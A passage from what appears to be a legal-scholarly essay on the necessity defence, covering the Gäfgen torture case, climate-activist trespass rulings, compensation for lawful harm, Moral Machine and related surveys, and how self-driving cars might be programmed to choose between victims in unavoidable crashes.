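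The moderate view is more convincing, because a legal alternative that is unavailable in practice does not avert the danger. If the housing office could have given the mother a room that night, a court can convict her without comparing her need with the owner's property. But if she would have had to wait a year, a court that still tells her to apply is ranking the owner's right to keep the flat empty above her and her child's need for shelter that winter, without admitting it.

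The same problem arises for people controlled by criminals. In 2024 Italy's Court of Cassation held that the necessity defence can apply to a victim of human trafficking who commits drug offences. Going to the police is a real alternative for such a victim only if they can protect her before the traffickers find out.

### A child's life against a suspect's dignity

On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, lured an eleven-year-old boy into his flat and suffocated him. He then demanded a million euros from the boy's parents, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). The police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him, but he claimed that other kidnappers were holding the boy.

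Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, believed the boy might still be alive, without food and in the cold. On the morning of 1 October he ordered a detective named Ennigkeit to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain and, if necessary, to have it inflicted under medical supervision. Daschner's heads of department had opposed the plan and suggested questioning Gäfgen further and confronting him with the boy's family. Ennigkeit made the threat, and after about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body.

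In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court convicted both officers, Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting it. It rejected the necessity defence because the threat violated human dignity, which allows no exceptions and no balancing of interests. The court could have relied on the heads of department and held that the officers had not exhausted milder methods. It might also have considered that the boy was already dead, so the danger Daschner perceived did not exist. Because the court relied on dignity instead, the conviction is good evidence of a ranking of interests, unlike most refusals of the defence.

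Many of the usual reasons for protecting a person harmed in a rescue were absent. Gäfgen was not a bystander. He had caused the supposed danger and could have ended the interrogation by telling the truth. The officers also threatened him with pain, not death. Comparing only what each person stood to lose would strongly favour the boy, and some argued that Daschner could have relied on defence of another person against an attack had the boy been alive. The court considered all of this irrelevant once the state had violated a suspect's dignity.

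As in the aircraft case, the German judges ranked the state's duty not to violate dignity above its duty to protect life. The ruling does not show that dignity itself outranks life for everyone, because the constitutional article the court relied on imposes a duty on state authorities. If the boy's father had made the threat, a court would have had to ask whether the same prohibition applied to him. Niggli argues in the Swiss newspaper NZZ (2005) that the state cannot simply adopt the justifications that private people have against one another.

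Lawyers had disagreed beforehand about whether torture could ever be permissible. According to Forum Recht, Geert Mackenroth, who chaired the German Judges' Association, said that one could imagine cases in which it was, then retreated under pressure from his members. Daschner denied ordering torture. He defined it as inflicting pain for its own sake, which would exclude most torture used in interrogations.

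The Regional Court was much more lenient in sentencing. It imposed fines of €3,600 on Ennigkeit and €10,800 on Daschner, payable only if they reoffended, partly because they had wanted only to save the boy. The court ignored the purpose of the threat in deciding whether it was lawful, but gave that purpose considerable weight in deciding how severely to punish the officers. Five civil-rights groups condemned the result in the Humanistische Union's *Mildes Urteil im Fall Daschner ist falsches Signal* ("Mild verdict in the Daschner case sends the wrong signal"), fearing that it would slowly erode the ban on torture.

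Gäfgen took his own case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber held in 2010 that not even the protection of human life can justify ill-treatment of this kind. The blog Strasbourg Observers (2010) notes that the ruling also covers ticking-bomb cases. The judges split eleven to six, according to the ECHR Blog (2010), but not over whether the threat was inhuman treatment. The partly dissenting judges wrote in a separate opinion that everyone involved, including the German government, agreed that it was.

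### The climate against a landowner's rights

In October 2020 about twenty people went onto a wooded plot in Flensburg, where a company had permission to build a hotel, and activists built tree houses there. Environmentalists had challenged the permit in court. On 19 February 2021 a private firm fenced off the site and began felling the trees. One activist stayed up in them for more than three days, then lowered himself on a rope and left. Prosecutors charged him with trespass.

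The Flensburg district court acquitted him in November 2022. Its judgment, AG Flensburg (2022), treats climate protection as an interest that section 34 of the German Criminal Code covers, partly because Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate. The judge considered the danger present because people could avert later damage only by acting now. The judge also allowed the activist some latitude in judging whether a milder method would have worked equally well, and found that climate protection substantially outweighed the owner's interest.

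This is one of the clearest rankings in any of the rulings, but it is unclear what the court compared. The global climate certainly matters more than one company's control of a building plot, but the activist could at most have saved the trees on that plot, and their effect on the climate must have been tiny. Two judges who both rank the climate above property could therefore decide the case differently. A judge who compares the kinds of interest will favour the activist, while one who compares the harm he averted with the harm he caused may well not.

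The acquittal drew immediate criticism. Karsten Nowrot's 2023 study, *Klimaschutz und Bahnhofswald, Verfassungsrecht und rechtfertigender Notstand im Strafrecht* ("Climate protection and the station wood, constitutional law and justifying necessity in criminal law"), calls the acquittal surprising in its subtitle. Verfassungsblog's *Klimanotstand über Gewaltenteilung* (2022) ("Climate emergency above the separation of powers") objects that the ruling damages the judiciary's reputation and encourages people to break the law. It adds that the owner had a building permit and that the challenge to the permit was before the courts. If the activist was justified, he was lawfully stopping the owner from doing something the city had lawfully permitted.

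In August 2023 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig overturned the acquittal because it considered the occupation neither suitable nor necessary for averting the danger (Climate Litigation Database, *OLG Schleswig-Holstein (Tree occupation in private forest)*). A court that decides the case on these grounds doesn't have to say whether the climate ranks above property. The case note *Baumbesetzung* (2024) ("Tree occupation") discusses a further obstacle, the principle that the defence is unavailable where the law provides a procedure for resolving the conflict. The opponents had already challenged the permit, but this was a real alternative to the occupation only if the administrative court could order a stop before the firm finished felling the trees.

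The Düsseldorf appeal court had also relied on a lawful alternative in its September 2022 ruling on a protest at the Garzweiler opencast mine, which Schneider discusses in *Rechtfertigung aus Klimaschutzgründen* ("Justification on climate-protection grounds"). The court held that people could have protested effectively against the expropriations there without entering the mine. That is true if their aim was to attract attention, but a demonstration at the gate would not have stopped the excavation. Whether the court finds an alternative therefore depends largely on how it describes the protesters' aim.

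In a similar reversal, a Swiss district court acquitted climate activists who had refused to leave a bank branch in Lausanne, but higher courts overturned the acquittal. The activists were protesting against the bank's investments in fossil fuels. The German association RAZ e.V. cites the acquittal in a template that activists can use in their own defence, but an overturned ruling is weak support.

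A Bavarian appeal court stated the objection to such defences more generally in a 2023 case about activists who had glued themselves to a road. It held that people's conviction that their views are superior does not give them a right to impose those views by illegal means. This is a persuasive argument about democracy, and it applies even if the activists are right about the climate, so the ruling does not show that the court valued traffic above the climate.

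### A patient's health against road safety

A driver who takes a badly injured friend to hospital after drinking puts strangers at risk to save someone he knows. Usually nobody gets hurt on the way, so the only harm is the risk. If a court counts only actual injuries, the driver harmed no one. If it counts the risk, it has to estimate how likely a crash was and how badly the friend needed a doctor, then decide whether a small chance of killing a stranger outweighs a larger chance of the friend dying.

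A court can avoid all this by asking whether the driver could have called an ambulance or found someone sober to drive. Even lawyers who take a strict view of lawful alternatives would allow a person to take a stranger's car for a dying patient where there is no phone signal. If there is a signal, the result depends on how long the ambulance would have taken. Under Stojanović's rule, nobody has to risk a milder method that might fail. This would help a driver whose friend could bleed to death before the ambulance arrived, but not one whose friend needed only a few stitches.

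These questions arise under Canadian law in a Nova Scotia case in which an impaired man drove a companion with a gashed head to hospital. Canadian law treats necessity only as an excuse, but still requires the harm to be proportionate.

### Paying for lawful harm

Someone who acted lawfully in necessity may still have to pay for the damage. In Italy, Article 2045 of the civil code entitles the injured person to an indemnity rather than full damages. The Court of Cassation held in 2003 that a judge who finds necessity in a claim for damages must apply the article even if nobody has asked for it.

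The hiker's case shows the purpose of compensation most clearly. When she burned the owner's furniture, she shifted part of her loss to him, and he has no reason to bear it once she is safe. Compensation returns that loss to her without making her act a crime. Her life outweighs his property, but the property is still his and still has value. Anyone who thinks, like Christie, that she owes nothing has to explain why the owner should pay for her rescue merely because his cabin was the nearest.

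The indemnity also depends on what difference the act made. A passenger on a Rome bus fell when the driver braked to avoid a car that had cut him off. The Court of Cassation upheld the denial of an indemnity, on the principle that nobody owes one for harm that would have happened anyway. Many German criminal lawyers refuse to apply this reasoning to someone who is about to die. The reasoning is less troubling in a dispute about money, because the court is only dividing a loss, not deciding whether someone was allowed to cause it.

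Compensation may also partly explain why property usually ranks below health and life. Money can replace a broken window but not two lost fingers. The loss of a home is harder to classify because an insurer can pay for the building but not for everything the family had in it.

Still, whether someone is owed compensation is a poor guide to whose interest ranks higher. Gäfgen's dignity prevailed over the attempt to save a child, but when he sought legal aid to sue the state for compensation, a Frankfurt appeal court thought the officers' convictions and the exclusion of his statements were enough redress. The Constitutional Court overturned that decision in 2008 because the question was too difficult to settle in a legal-aid application. The supermarket's property interest gave way to Ostriakov's hunger, but the supermarket could arguably still claim the price of the food.

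Ostriakov could hardly have paid such a claim. The legal scholars Michael Pawlik and Steven Heyman argue that an owner who has to tolerate a necessary intrusion stands in for the state, which has failed to help the person in need. On this theory, the owner should be able to recover the loss from the state, so the Italian state would owe the supermarket €4.07.

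## Surveys and experiments on how lawyers and the public rank lives

Rulings and articles show which positions lawyers take on killing to save life, but not how many take each one, which a survey could measure directly. Shvets and Kuchuk both object to the literal reading of Ukraine's Article 39, but two articles cannot show whether most Ukrainian judges agree. Scholars also tend to write when they think others are wrong, so the literature may exaggerate how much lawyers disagree.

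### What researchers have asked lawyers

No survey appears to have asked judges, prosecutors or legal scholars how they rank interests under the necessity defence. The claim that lawyers disagree is therefore based on what some of them have written and decided. But researchers have compared lawyers with other people on related questions, mostly about harm and punishment.

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compares 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with a control group of 64 people. The researchers tested whether a wrongdoer's mental state, gruesome descriptions of the harm and participants' physiological arousal influenced their judgments. All three groups overestimated the damage from intentional harm relative to accidental harm. The judges and attorneys were less biased than the control group when rating accidental harm and choosing punishments for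 it, and gruesome language and arousal influenced them less.

The tendency to overestimate intentional harm could matter in necessity cases. The hiker smashes the window on purpose, while nobody intends the blizzard. A judge with this tendency might therefore overestimate the harm caused relative to the harm averted, and convict someone who should go free. This is only a possibility, because the participants were judging wrongdoers, not rescuers. The lawyers' resistance to gruesome language is even weaker evidence of how they rank lives, since two judges can both ignore such language and still disagree about whether five deaths outweigh one.

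Other comparisons are less directly relevant. *Effective connectivity and criminal sentencing decisions*, a brain-imaging study, compares 28 laypeople with 38 legal experts, but 30 of the experts had only just passed the bar examination. *Some Aspects of Moral Reasoning of Law Students* (2018), from the University of Zadar in Croatia, compares 350 law students with 230 students of other social sciences and the humanities. In the United States, Landsman and McNeel concluded in 2004 that law school had no significant effect on students' moral judgment. Field of study may still make a difference in trolley cases. Among 1,084 students, those in medicine and health sciences and those in national security and military studies were more willing than students of other subjects to sacrifice one person to save five. This comparison cannot show whether their education changed their views or whether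 people with different views chose different subjects.

A useful survey of lawyers would have to ask separately what the law permits and what it should permit. Baulin and Lisova both think Article 39 lets a driver kill one pedestrian to save himself, so they would seem to agree if the survey asked only whether he is guilty. In Ukraine, the most revealing case to ask about would be a driver who kills two people to save himself, because Article 39 does not settle that case.

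### The Moral Machine

Researchers have far more data on the public, most of it from a website called the Moral Machine, which a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

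A session consisted of thirteen such dilemmas. The software varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Because many factors changed at once, the team could estimate the effect of each by averaging over the others. For age, the estimate is

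ΔP = P(a younger character is spared) − P(an older character is spared) = 0.49.

When either a younger or an older group must die, the probabilities of sparing each add up to 1, so a difference of 0.49 means people spared the younger group about three times in four.

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also tended to spare pedestrians crossing legally, which loosely resembles Stojanović's rule that a rescuer who must choose a victim should choose the person who caused the danger. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status. The software sometimes added other characters, and users spared a lone criminal less often than a dog.

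Two distinctions that matter a great deal to lawyers hardly influenced these choices. German lawyers often say that killing is worse than failing to rescue, but Moral Machine users only weakly preferred letting the car stay on course. They also only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, although the passengers chose to travel in the car. These results don't necessarily mean that the public would acquit the switchman. The car is already moving and will kill someone whether or not it changes course, so the case is closer to that of the pilot in the burning aircraft. Users were also choosing between two pictures, without having to do the killing or decide whether it was lawful.

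ΔP also measures how often a factor changes the choice in the cases users saw, not an exchange rate, such as how many old people they would let die to save one child. Suppose one user cares about age only when everything else is equal, and another would let five old people die to save a child. Both will spare a child rather than one old person every time. A court comparing two fingers with a home needs an exchange rate, so it could not use figures like these even if they covered fingers and homes.

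### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some other countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, and the preference for people of higher status followed the same pattern. Users in the Southern cluster also had an especially strong preference for women and fit people, and a much weaker preference for humans over pets.

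Ukraine, Russia, Germany and the United States all belong to the Western cluster, even though the Ukrainian, Russian and German codes and the Model Penal Code set different thresholds for necessity. So there is little reason to think the thresholds differ because people in the four countries rank lives very differently. That explanation remains possible, because the survey included no question about what should happen when the harm caused equals the harm averted.

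People in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing those of higher status. Across the whole sample, personal characteristics made little difference. Nearly half a million users answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed a preference. For example, both men and women spared women more often than men, though the preference was stronger among women.

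These users chose to visit the website, so they don't represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their sample resembles the internet users who are interested in driverless cars and likely to buy them early. The sample's large size doesn't correct for this, because adding more visitors of the same kind only makes the estimate of their preferences more precise.

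The dilemmas also leave out probability. Users knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, while a real driver or car would have to estimate both. The team has since described a more realistic problem, in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One computer program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but the second gives almost all the benefit to the people in cars. The programs are equal under a rule that only counts deaths, and the Moral Machine data can't be used to decide between them either, because nobody was asked how to divide a risk.

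### Ranking people or treating them equally

Moral Machine users could not answer that the car should ignore a person's age. The psychologists Bigman and Gray gave people that option. They asked, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people and save children, kill children and save elderly people, or treat their lives equally. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment. It was also the most common answer to six of the other seven questions. The exception was the question of whether to save more people or fewer.

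This seems to strongly support the German view that lives rank equally regardless of age, but Awad and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the options for favouring one group contained the word "kill", while the option for equal treatment did not. Bigman and Gray had changed the wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

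Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished results from the Moral Machine. After the thirteen dilemmas, users could set a slider for each factor, choosing the midpoint if they thought it should not count. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for pedestrians crossing legally remained strong. For inaction, pedestrians, fitness and sex, the most common setting was the midpoint.

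The sliders' starting positions make these results less decisive. Each slider started near the position that the user's earlier choices implied, and people often stay close to a starting point. The team found much the same pattern among users who had moved each slider, but those users could still have been influenced by where it started.

In the dilemmas, users tended to spare executives over homeless people, but when they could state their view directly with the sliders, they wanted social status to make no difference. This stated view matches Radutniy's refusal to count the three homeless victims' way of life against them. A preference that people reject once they notice it is poor evidence of the values they would want in a law.

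The two methods also resemble different legal tasks. Bigman and Gray's participants chose a general policy, as a legislature does, while Moral Machine users decided particular cases, as a court does. But Moral Machine users did not have a court's option of refusing to compare the victims, as Lord Coleridge did.

### When the passenger's life is one's own

People who judge an accident from outside may be more willing to decide by the number of lives saved than people who imagine themselves in the car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) examined this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, using six online surveys of US residents, each paid 25 cents.

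In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the next survey, of 451 people, average approval of the sacrifice was 23 per cent when it would save one pedestrian and became strong when it could save five or more. This pattern is closer to the German requirement that the protected interest substantially outweigh the sacrificed one than to a rule that any surplus is enough, although German law would not apply that requirement to lives.

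Another survey included something close to an equal-harm case. Participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car, and gave few points to a program that would swerve into one pedestrian to save another. For anyone who, like Baulin, wants courts to consult public morality, this is weak evidence against the literal reading of Ukraine's Article 39. It is weak because the participants were Americans and may have thought the swerve pointless rather than wrong. The car was also saving a stranger, while the Ukrainian driver is saving himself.

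When the participants imagined a relative in the car with them, their average rating of the sacrifice was still above the midpoint of the scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it had to kill ten or twenty pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person has a reason to ride in one that protects its passengers.

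The participants also didn't want a law requiring every car to minimise deaths. In a survey of 376 people, respondents considered the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms, but average support was below the midpoint in every version. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars. They add that these were early opinions about a new issue and might change.

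The participants aren't necessarily hypocrites, because a person can admire someone who dies for strangers without thinking that he must do the same or that the law may force him to. Stojanović's limited solidarity makes a similar distinction, since it never requires anyone to give up his life. In the surveys, participants judged which outcome was more moral, and this wording doesn't distinguish duty from heroism.

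### How the law changes people's answers

Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, made that distinction and tested whether people's moral judgments depend on what they think the law is. He told 952 American adults about a driverless car controlled by an AI system called Charlie. Charlie swerves to avoid a tree falling towards the road, and the car is now heading for two cyclists. If it continues, it will seriously injure both. If it swerves again, it will crash into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger, who owns the car.

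Huang randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the story. In the first, the law required the car to prioritise its passengers' safety. In the second, the law required it to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers. In the third, the law did not cover such situations. Huang then told all participants that Charlie had chosen the ditch and asked whether the decision was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

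| What participants learned about the law | Prohibited | Permissible | Required | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
| No law | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

The share who thought the sacrifice was morally required was 14.4 percentage points higher when the law required it than when the law required the opposite. If the law had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The share who thought the sacrifice was prohibited was lower when the law required it, as expected.

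Most people may have been unaffected. If only about 14 people in every 100 had changed their minds, that would account for the difference between the two distributions of answers, although more could have done so if some moved in opposite directions. Nearly 84 per cent of those who thought the law protected passengers still considered Charlie's illegal decision permissible or required. When there was no law, only about a third thought the sacrifice was a duty. This supports the more charitable reading of the earlier surveys, that people approve of a sacrifice without thinking anyone has to make it.

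Huang chose details that avoid some of the distinctions lawyers argue about in the switchman's case. The falling tree leaves everyone more or less blameless, and the car's first swerve makes it unclear which outcome would count as letting events take their course. But the design also limits what he could show. The experiment uses a single story in which nobody dies, and the law in it is imaginary and mentions no penalty. Participants also had to answer a question about the law before they learned Charlie's decision, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about.

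The experiment makes it harder to treat public opinion as independent evidence of what the law should be. If a legislature requires cars to minimise casualties and a survey ten years later finds that most people approve, some of them may approve because of the law. Huang calls this a feedback loop, though he tested only whether law influences opinion, not the reverse. He found a similar effect earlier with a human decision-maker and a runaway train. Columbia Law School's *Students Assist Professor Bert Huang in Empirical Study of Law* quotes his suggestion that people's impressions of the law, however vague, may already have shaped the intuitions researchers observe.

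The Moral Machine gave users no information about what the law required of the car, so they may have relied on their own impressions of the law. This especially affects comparisons between countries, because a German and a Ukrainian may have different legal rules in mind when they look at the same picture. Lawyers may be more or less sensitive than laypeople to what the law requires, but Huang's results cannot show which, because he excluded anyone who had attended law school.

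He also asked the participants who thought Charlie's decision was morally prohibited which parties should bear some responsibility for it. They could name more than one. Two thirds named the company that had created Charlie, 43 per cent named the lawmakers, 32 per cent the car's owner and 11 per cent Charlie. Many people evidently think that lawmakers share responsibility for such a decision even when a machine makes it.

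### Whether the surveys ignore the law

Critics object to the Moral Machine's reliance on popular opinion as well as to its sample. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that crowdsourced morality "doesn't make the AI ethical". A widely shared preference can still be bad, as the preference for saving executives over homeless people seems to be.

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attacks the project more broadly. As he reconstructs its argument, researchers discover what the public prefers, use this to claim popular acceptance, treat that acceptance as a moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others. He thinks the argument fails at every step and rests on reckless assumptions about the law. English law does not allow necessity as a defence to murder, so a majority's preference could not make it lawful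 to kill a pedestrian. Harris acknowledges the conjoined twins case but says the judgment applied only to that case.

Harris slightly overstates how narrow that judgment was, since Lord Justice Ward listed conditions that another case could in principle meet. A car that swerves into a healthy pedestrian would not meet them, so the objection is strong in England. It is weaker under codes that might allow the killing, such as the Model Penal Code or, read literally, Ukraine's. The objection also cannot settle what the law ought to be, because a legislature considering a change can reasonably want to know what people think.

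Awad and colleagues had already denied that popularity makes a choice morally permissible. They wrote in the original study that public preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of policy, and that legislators need not let self-driving cars favour children. They argued that governments still need to know these preferences, because people may otherwise refuse to buy the cars and because a government that overrides public opinion will have to explain itself after an accident. Members of the team have since added that experts should write the rules, and could use public opinion to break a tie when they disagree.

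This answers much of what Harris says about moral licence, but he had some reason to read the project as he did. Near the end of the study, Awad and colleagues look forward to a community deciding what is right and then making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which goes well beyond informing a legislature.

Baulin's appeal to society's hierarchy of values has a similar problem, because he does not explain how a judge would find out what it is. A judge who relied on responses to the Moral Machine's dilemmas would conclude that a driver who killed an old man to save himself caused less harm than one who killed a child, whereas a judge who relied on Bigman and Gray's survey would treat the two harms as equal.

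## Arguments for and against leaving the choice to a machine

Surveys can record what people want a driverless car to do in a crash, but somebody still has to write its instructions. If the car then kills a pedestrian, a prosecutor may ask whether writing them was a crime. Delegation means leaving the choice between harms to an AI system, either by having the developer fix a rule in advance or by letting the system judge each situation for itself. Radutniy, the Ukrainian lawyer who applied Article 39 to drivers, has considered both forms and assigns responsibility differently in each.

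### Building Article 39 into a car

Radutniy argued in 2017 that when a car drives itself, its developer should bear the same degree of responsibility as a human driver would. The developer must therefore program the car to make the comparison that Article 39 requires of a driver, so that it saves its passengers only if doing so does not cause more harm than it prevents.

However, Article 39 settles only which acts are not crimes. Suppose the brakes have failed and either the car's only passenger or one pedestrian must die. On the literal reading, both outcomes are lawful. A human driver can pick one, but a program needs an instruction, so the developer has to add a preference that the article does not contain. She also has to settle everything the article leaves undefined, such as whether two deaths outweigh one and whether to multiply harm by probability. A judge can acquit the hiker in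 the cabin without assigning values to the burnt chairs and the finger, but a developer whose car compares harms has to choose such values.

Timing is another difficulty, because necessity requires a present danger and nobody is in danger when the developer writes the program. The best reply is that the program harms nobody until the brakes fail, and by then the danger is present. But a court that accepted this reply would be applying the defence to something the developer did months or years before the accident.

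### Why a driver's excuse does not protect a developer

A driver with one second to react may escape punishment even if he caused too much harm, because he acted by reflex, was too agitated to weigh the harms, or feared for his own life. These excuses don't apply to the developer, who is not frightened or in danger, has months to think, and can consult a lawyer.

Suppose the driver of a full school bus suddenly meets an obstacle and can save everyone on board only by running over a pedestrian on the pavement. If he does so, he acts unlawfully under German law, but section 35 may excuse him. If a developer programs a driverless bus to do the same, the killing is also unlawful, and she does not have that excuse. The unwritten excuse that many scholars would grant the switchman may not help her either, because she was under no acute pressure. On this view, prosecutors could charge both her and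 the managers who approved the program with intentional homicide.

Santoni de Sio (2017) argues more generally, in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, that if necessity were only an excuse for people overwhelmed by sudden and tragic events, nobody could ever permissibly instruct a machine in advance to harm someone. He contrasts two English cases. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise was sinking, passengers who were in extreme danger and had little time threw a man into the sea because he was blocking a rope ladder. The surgeons who separated the conjoined twins acted only after judges had carefully considered the operation and approved it. So necessity can also justify a planned killing, which is the kind of defence a developer needs.

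The differences between the criminal codes therefore matter more for developers than for drivers. A German driver who kills one pedestrian to save himself would probably go unpunished anyway, but a developer needs a criminal code that makes the killing itself lawful.

### Choosing for people nobody can identify

The developer may benefit from not knowing, when she writes the program, who will be on the pavement. The workers on Welzel's siding were safe until the switchman acted, but at this stage no particular person has a safe position to lose. Anyone might later be the lone pedestrian, or one of a group that the program spares. Some German lawyers conclude that the law gives her no compelling reason to favour either the lone pedestrian or the group, and that she may try to give as many people as possible a chance of survival.

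Suppose a crash threatens five people on one side of the road and one on the other, and a person is equally likely to be any of the six. Her chance of dying in the crash is 5/6 if cars always hit the larger group and 1/6 if they always hit the smaller one. Everyone therefore has good reason to prefer that cars hit the smaller group, even though nobody's life counts for more than anyone else's.

But people are not equally likely to be in each position. Someone who cycles to work alone will more often be the one, and someone who takes the bus will more often be among the five, so the rule that minimises deaths may be worse for the cyclist.

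Thomson made a similar argument about track workers. She imagined a crew who are assigned tasks at random each day and are told when they join that a few of them may be killed in an emergency to save more. She thought reasonable workers would agree to this. Santoni de Sio repeats Christie's objection that nobody really makes such agreements, and pedestrians have not even been asked to. He adds that a victim's consent would not justify a killing in criminal law anyway.

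Germany's Aviation Security Act, which allowed the state to shoot down hijacked aircraft, was also a general rule written before anyone knew who would be on the plane, and the Constitutional Court still held that it violated the passengers' dignity. The comparison with a self-driving car is not exact, because the car's manufacturer is a private company, but it becomes closer if a legislature prescribes the car's program.

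Deciding in advance also makes it harder to rely on the difference between killing and failing to rescue. The switchman can leave the lever alone, but the developer has to program the car even to stay on course, and on a bend it isn't clear whether that means following the road or driving straight ahead. Some German lawyers therefore see her as facing two prohibitions at once, one against programming the car to kill the people ahead and one against programming it to kill the person beside the road. This is a good reason to doubt that staying on course is always innocent. Still, a car that brakes and keeps to its lane is easier for other people to predict, and a pedestrian on the pavement has some reason to expect it to stay off.

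### Hitting whoever broke the rules

Article 39 does not distinguish between pedestrians who cross on green and those who cross on red, but in 2019 Radutniy proposed that driverless cars should do so. He expects such cars never to break traffic rules and would program them to save people who obey the rules and harm those who break them. He suggests treating rule-breakers less favourably, as self-defence law already treats attackers. He also expects everyone to behave better if they know that a violation has unavoidable consequences. If the rule-breaker is a child, he holds the people looking after the child morally responsible.

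The comparison with self-defence is weak, because a careless pedestrian is not attacking anyone. The deterrent effect would probably be small, since a person who runs across on red already risks death, and the added risk of becoming the chosen victim in a rare kind of accident will deter few people. The argument about children is weaker still, because the child would die for what may be the parents' fault. German civil law does not hold children under ten responsible for road accidents, and a lawyer who otherwise counts fault against a victim could make an exception for them.

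Santoni de Sio rejects targeting negligent pedestrians. In *Goddard and Walker v Greenwood* (2003), an English court held a pedestrian 80 per cent responsible for his injuries because he had crossed against the lights. The driver still had to pay part of the damages, since a green light did not relieve him of the duty to look. Another English judge called cars "potentially dangerous weapons". In criminal law, a victim's negligence does not clear the driver unless it was the sole proximate cause of the death. Santoni de Sio infers that a car may not hit a pedestrian or cyclist when it could hit another vehicle instead, however careless the pedestrian or cyclist was.

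These rulings concern drivers who could have avoided the accident by taking more care. They offer less guidance when someone will be hit whatever the car does. Even then, fault could serve as a tie-breaker between two people facing the same injury, which is how Stojanović uses it.

Radutniy does not want social status to count. He warns that if it did, the president's car would take priority over the prosecutor general's, and a member of parliament's over a schoolteacher's, until society had divided into castes. Yet he also suggests that the Moral Machine results, with certain refinements, could be part of the data that guide the cars. Somebody would first have to remove the users' preference for people of higher status, and would need a standard from outside the results to decide which preferences to keep.

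### Autonomy and solidarity instead of the fewest deaths

*Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, by the criminal lawyer Coca-Vila (2017), argues that neither the passengers' interests nor the total amount of harm should decide how a self-driving car acts in a dilemma. Coca-Vila acknowledges that people may refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them, but argues that a passenger's wish to live does not make it lawful to kill a pedestrian. He also does not accept that society is a kind of large person whose losses the law should minimise. He argues that although people may sacrifice their own car to avoid a serious injury to themselves, this doesn't explain why the law should let someone else sacrifice it to save a stranger.

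He starts instead from autonomy, meaning that each person bears their own bad luck unless someone else is responsible for the danger. Solidarity is a narrow exception, under which a person must accept a minor loss to spare another a much greater one. This is close to Stojanović's limited solidarity, and Coca-Vila uses it to write instructions for five crashes:

- The brakes fail, and either the only passenger or a pedestrian on the pavement will die.
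- Ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and the car can avoid them only by hitting an elderly cyclist.
- The passenger will die unless the car enters an emergency braking lane, where it will kill two children who are playing there.
- If the car brakes for a careless pedestrian, a motorcyclist who is following too closely will die.
- The car will kill a motorcyclist without a helmet unless it changes lanes and slightly injures one who is wearing a helmet.

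The table compares his answers with a rule that minimises deaths and with Radutniy's two rules. The first of Radutniy's rules is to compare the harms under Article 39, counting lives as he does, and the second is to let harm fall on whoever broke the traffic rules.

| Crash | Fewest deaths | Radutniy's two rules | Coca-Vila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger or pedestrian | Tie | The car may save the passenger | The passenger dies |
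| Ten pedestrians or one cyclist | The cyclist dies | The rules conflict | The ten pedestrians die |
| Passenger or two children | The passenger dies | The rules conflict if the children broke a traffic rule | The children die |
| Pedestrian or motorcyclist | Tie | No answer if both broke a rule | The car draws lots |
| Death without a helmet or slight injury with one | The rider with the helmet is hurt | The rules conflict | The rider with the helmet is hurt |

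Radutniy's proposal does not settle the second crash. Article 39, by his way of counting, favours the ten pedestrians, but his rule about fault favours the cyclist, and he does not say which comes first. Coca-Vila would protect the cyclist. Because the ten caused the danger, he argues, they may shift it to the cyclist only if their interest substantially outweighs the cyclist's, and he refuses to add their lives together. He argues that the law could not leave one person to drown because a thousand others would otherwise suffer jellyfish stings. That is convincing about stings, but it shows only that many small harms do not add up to a death, not that ten deaths are no worse than one.

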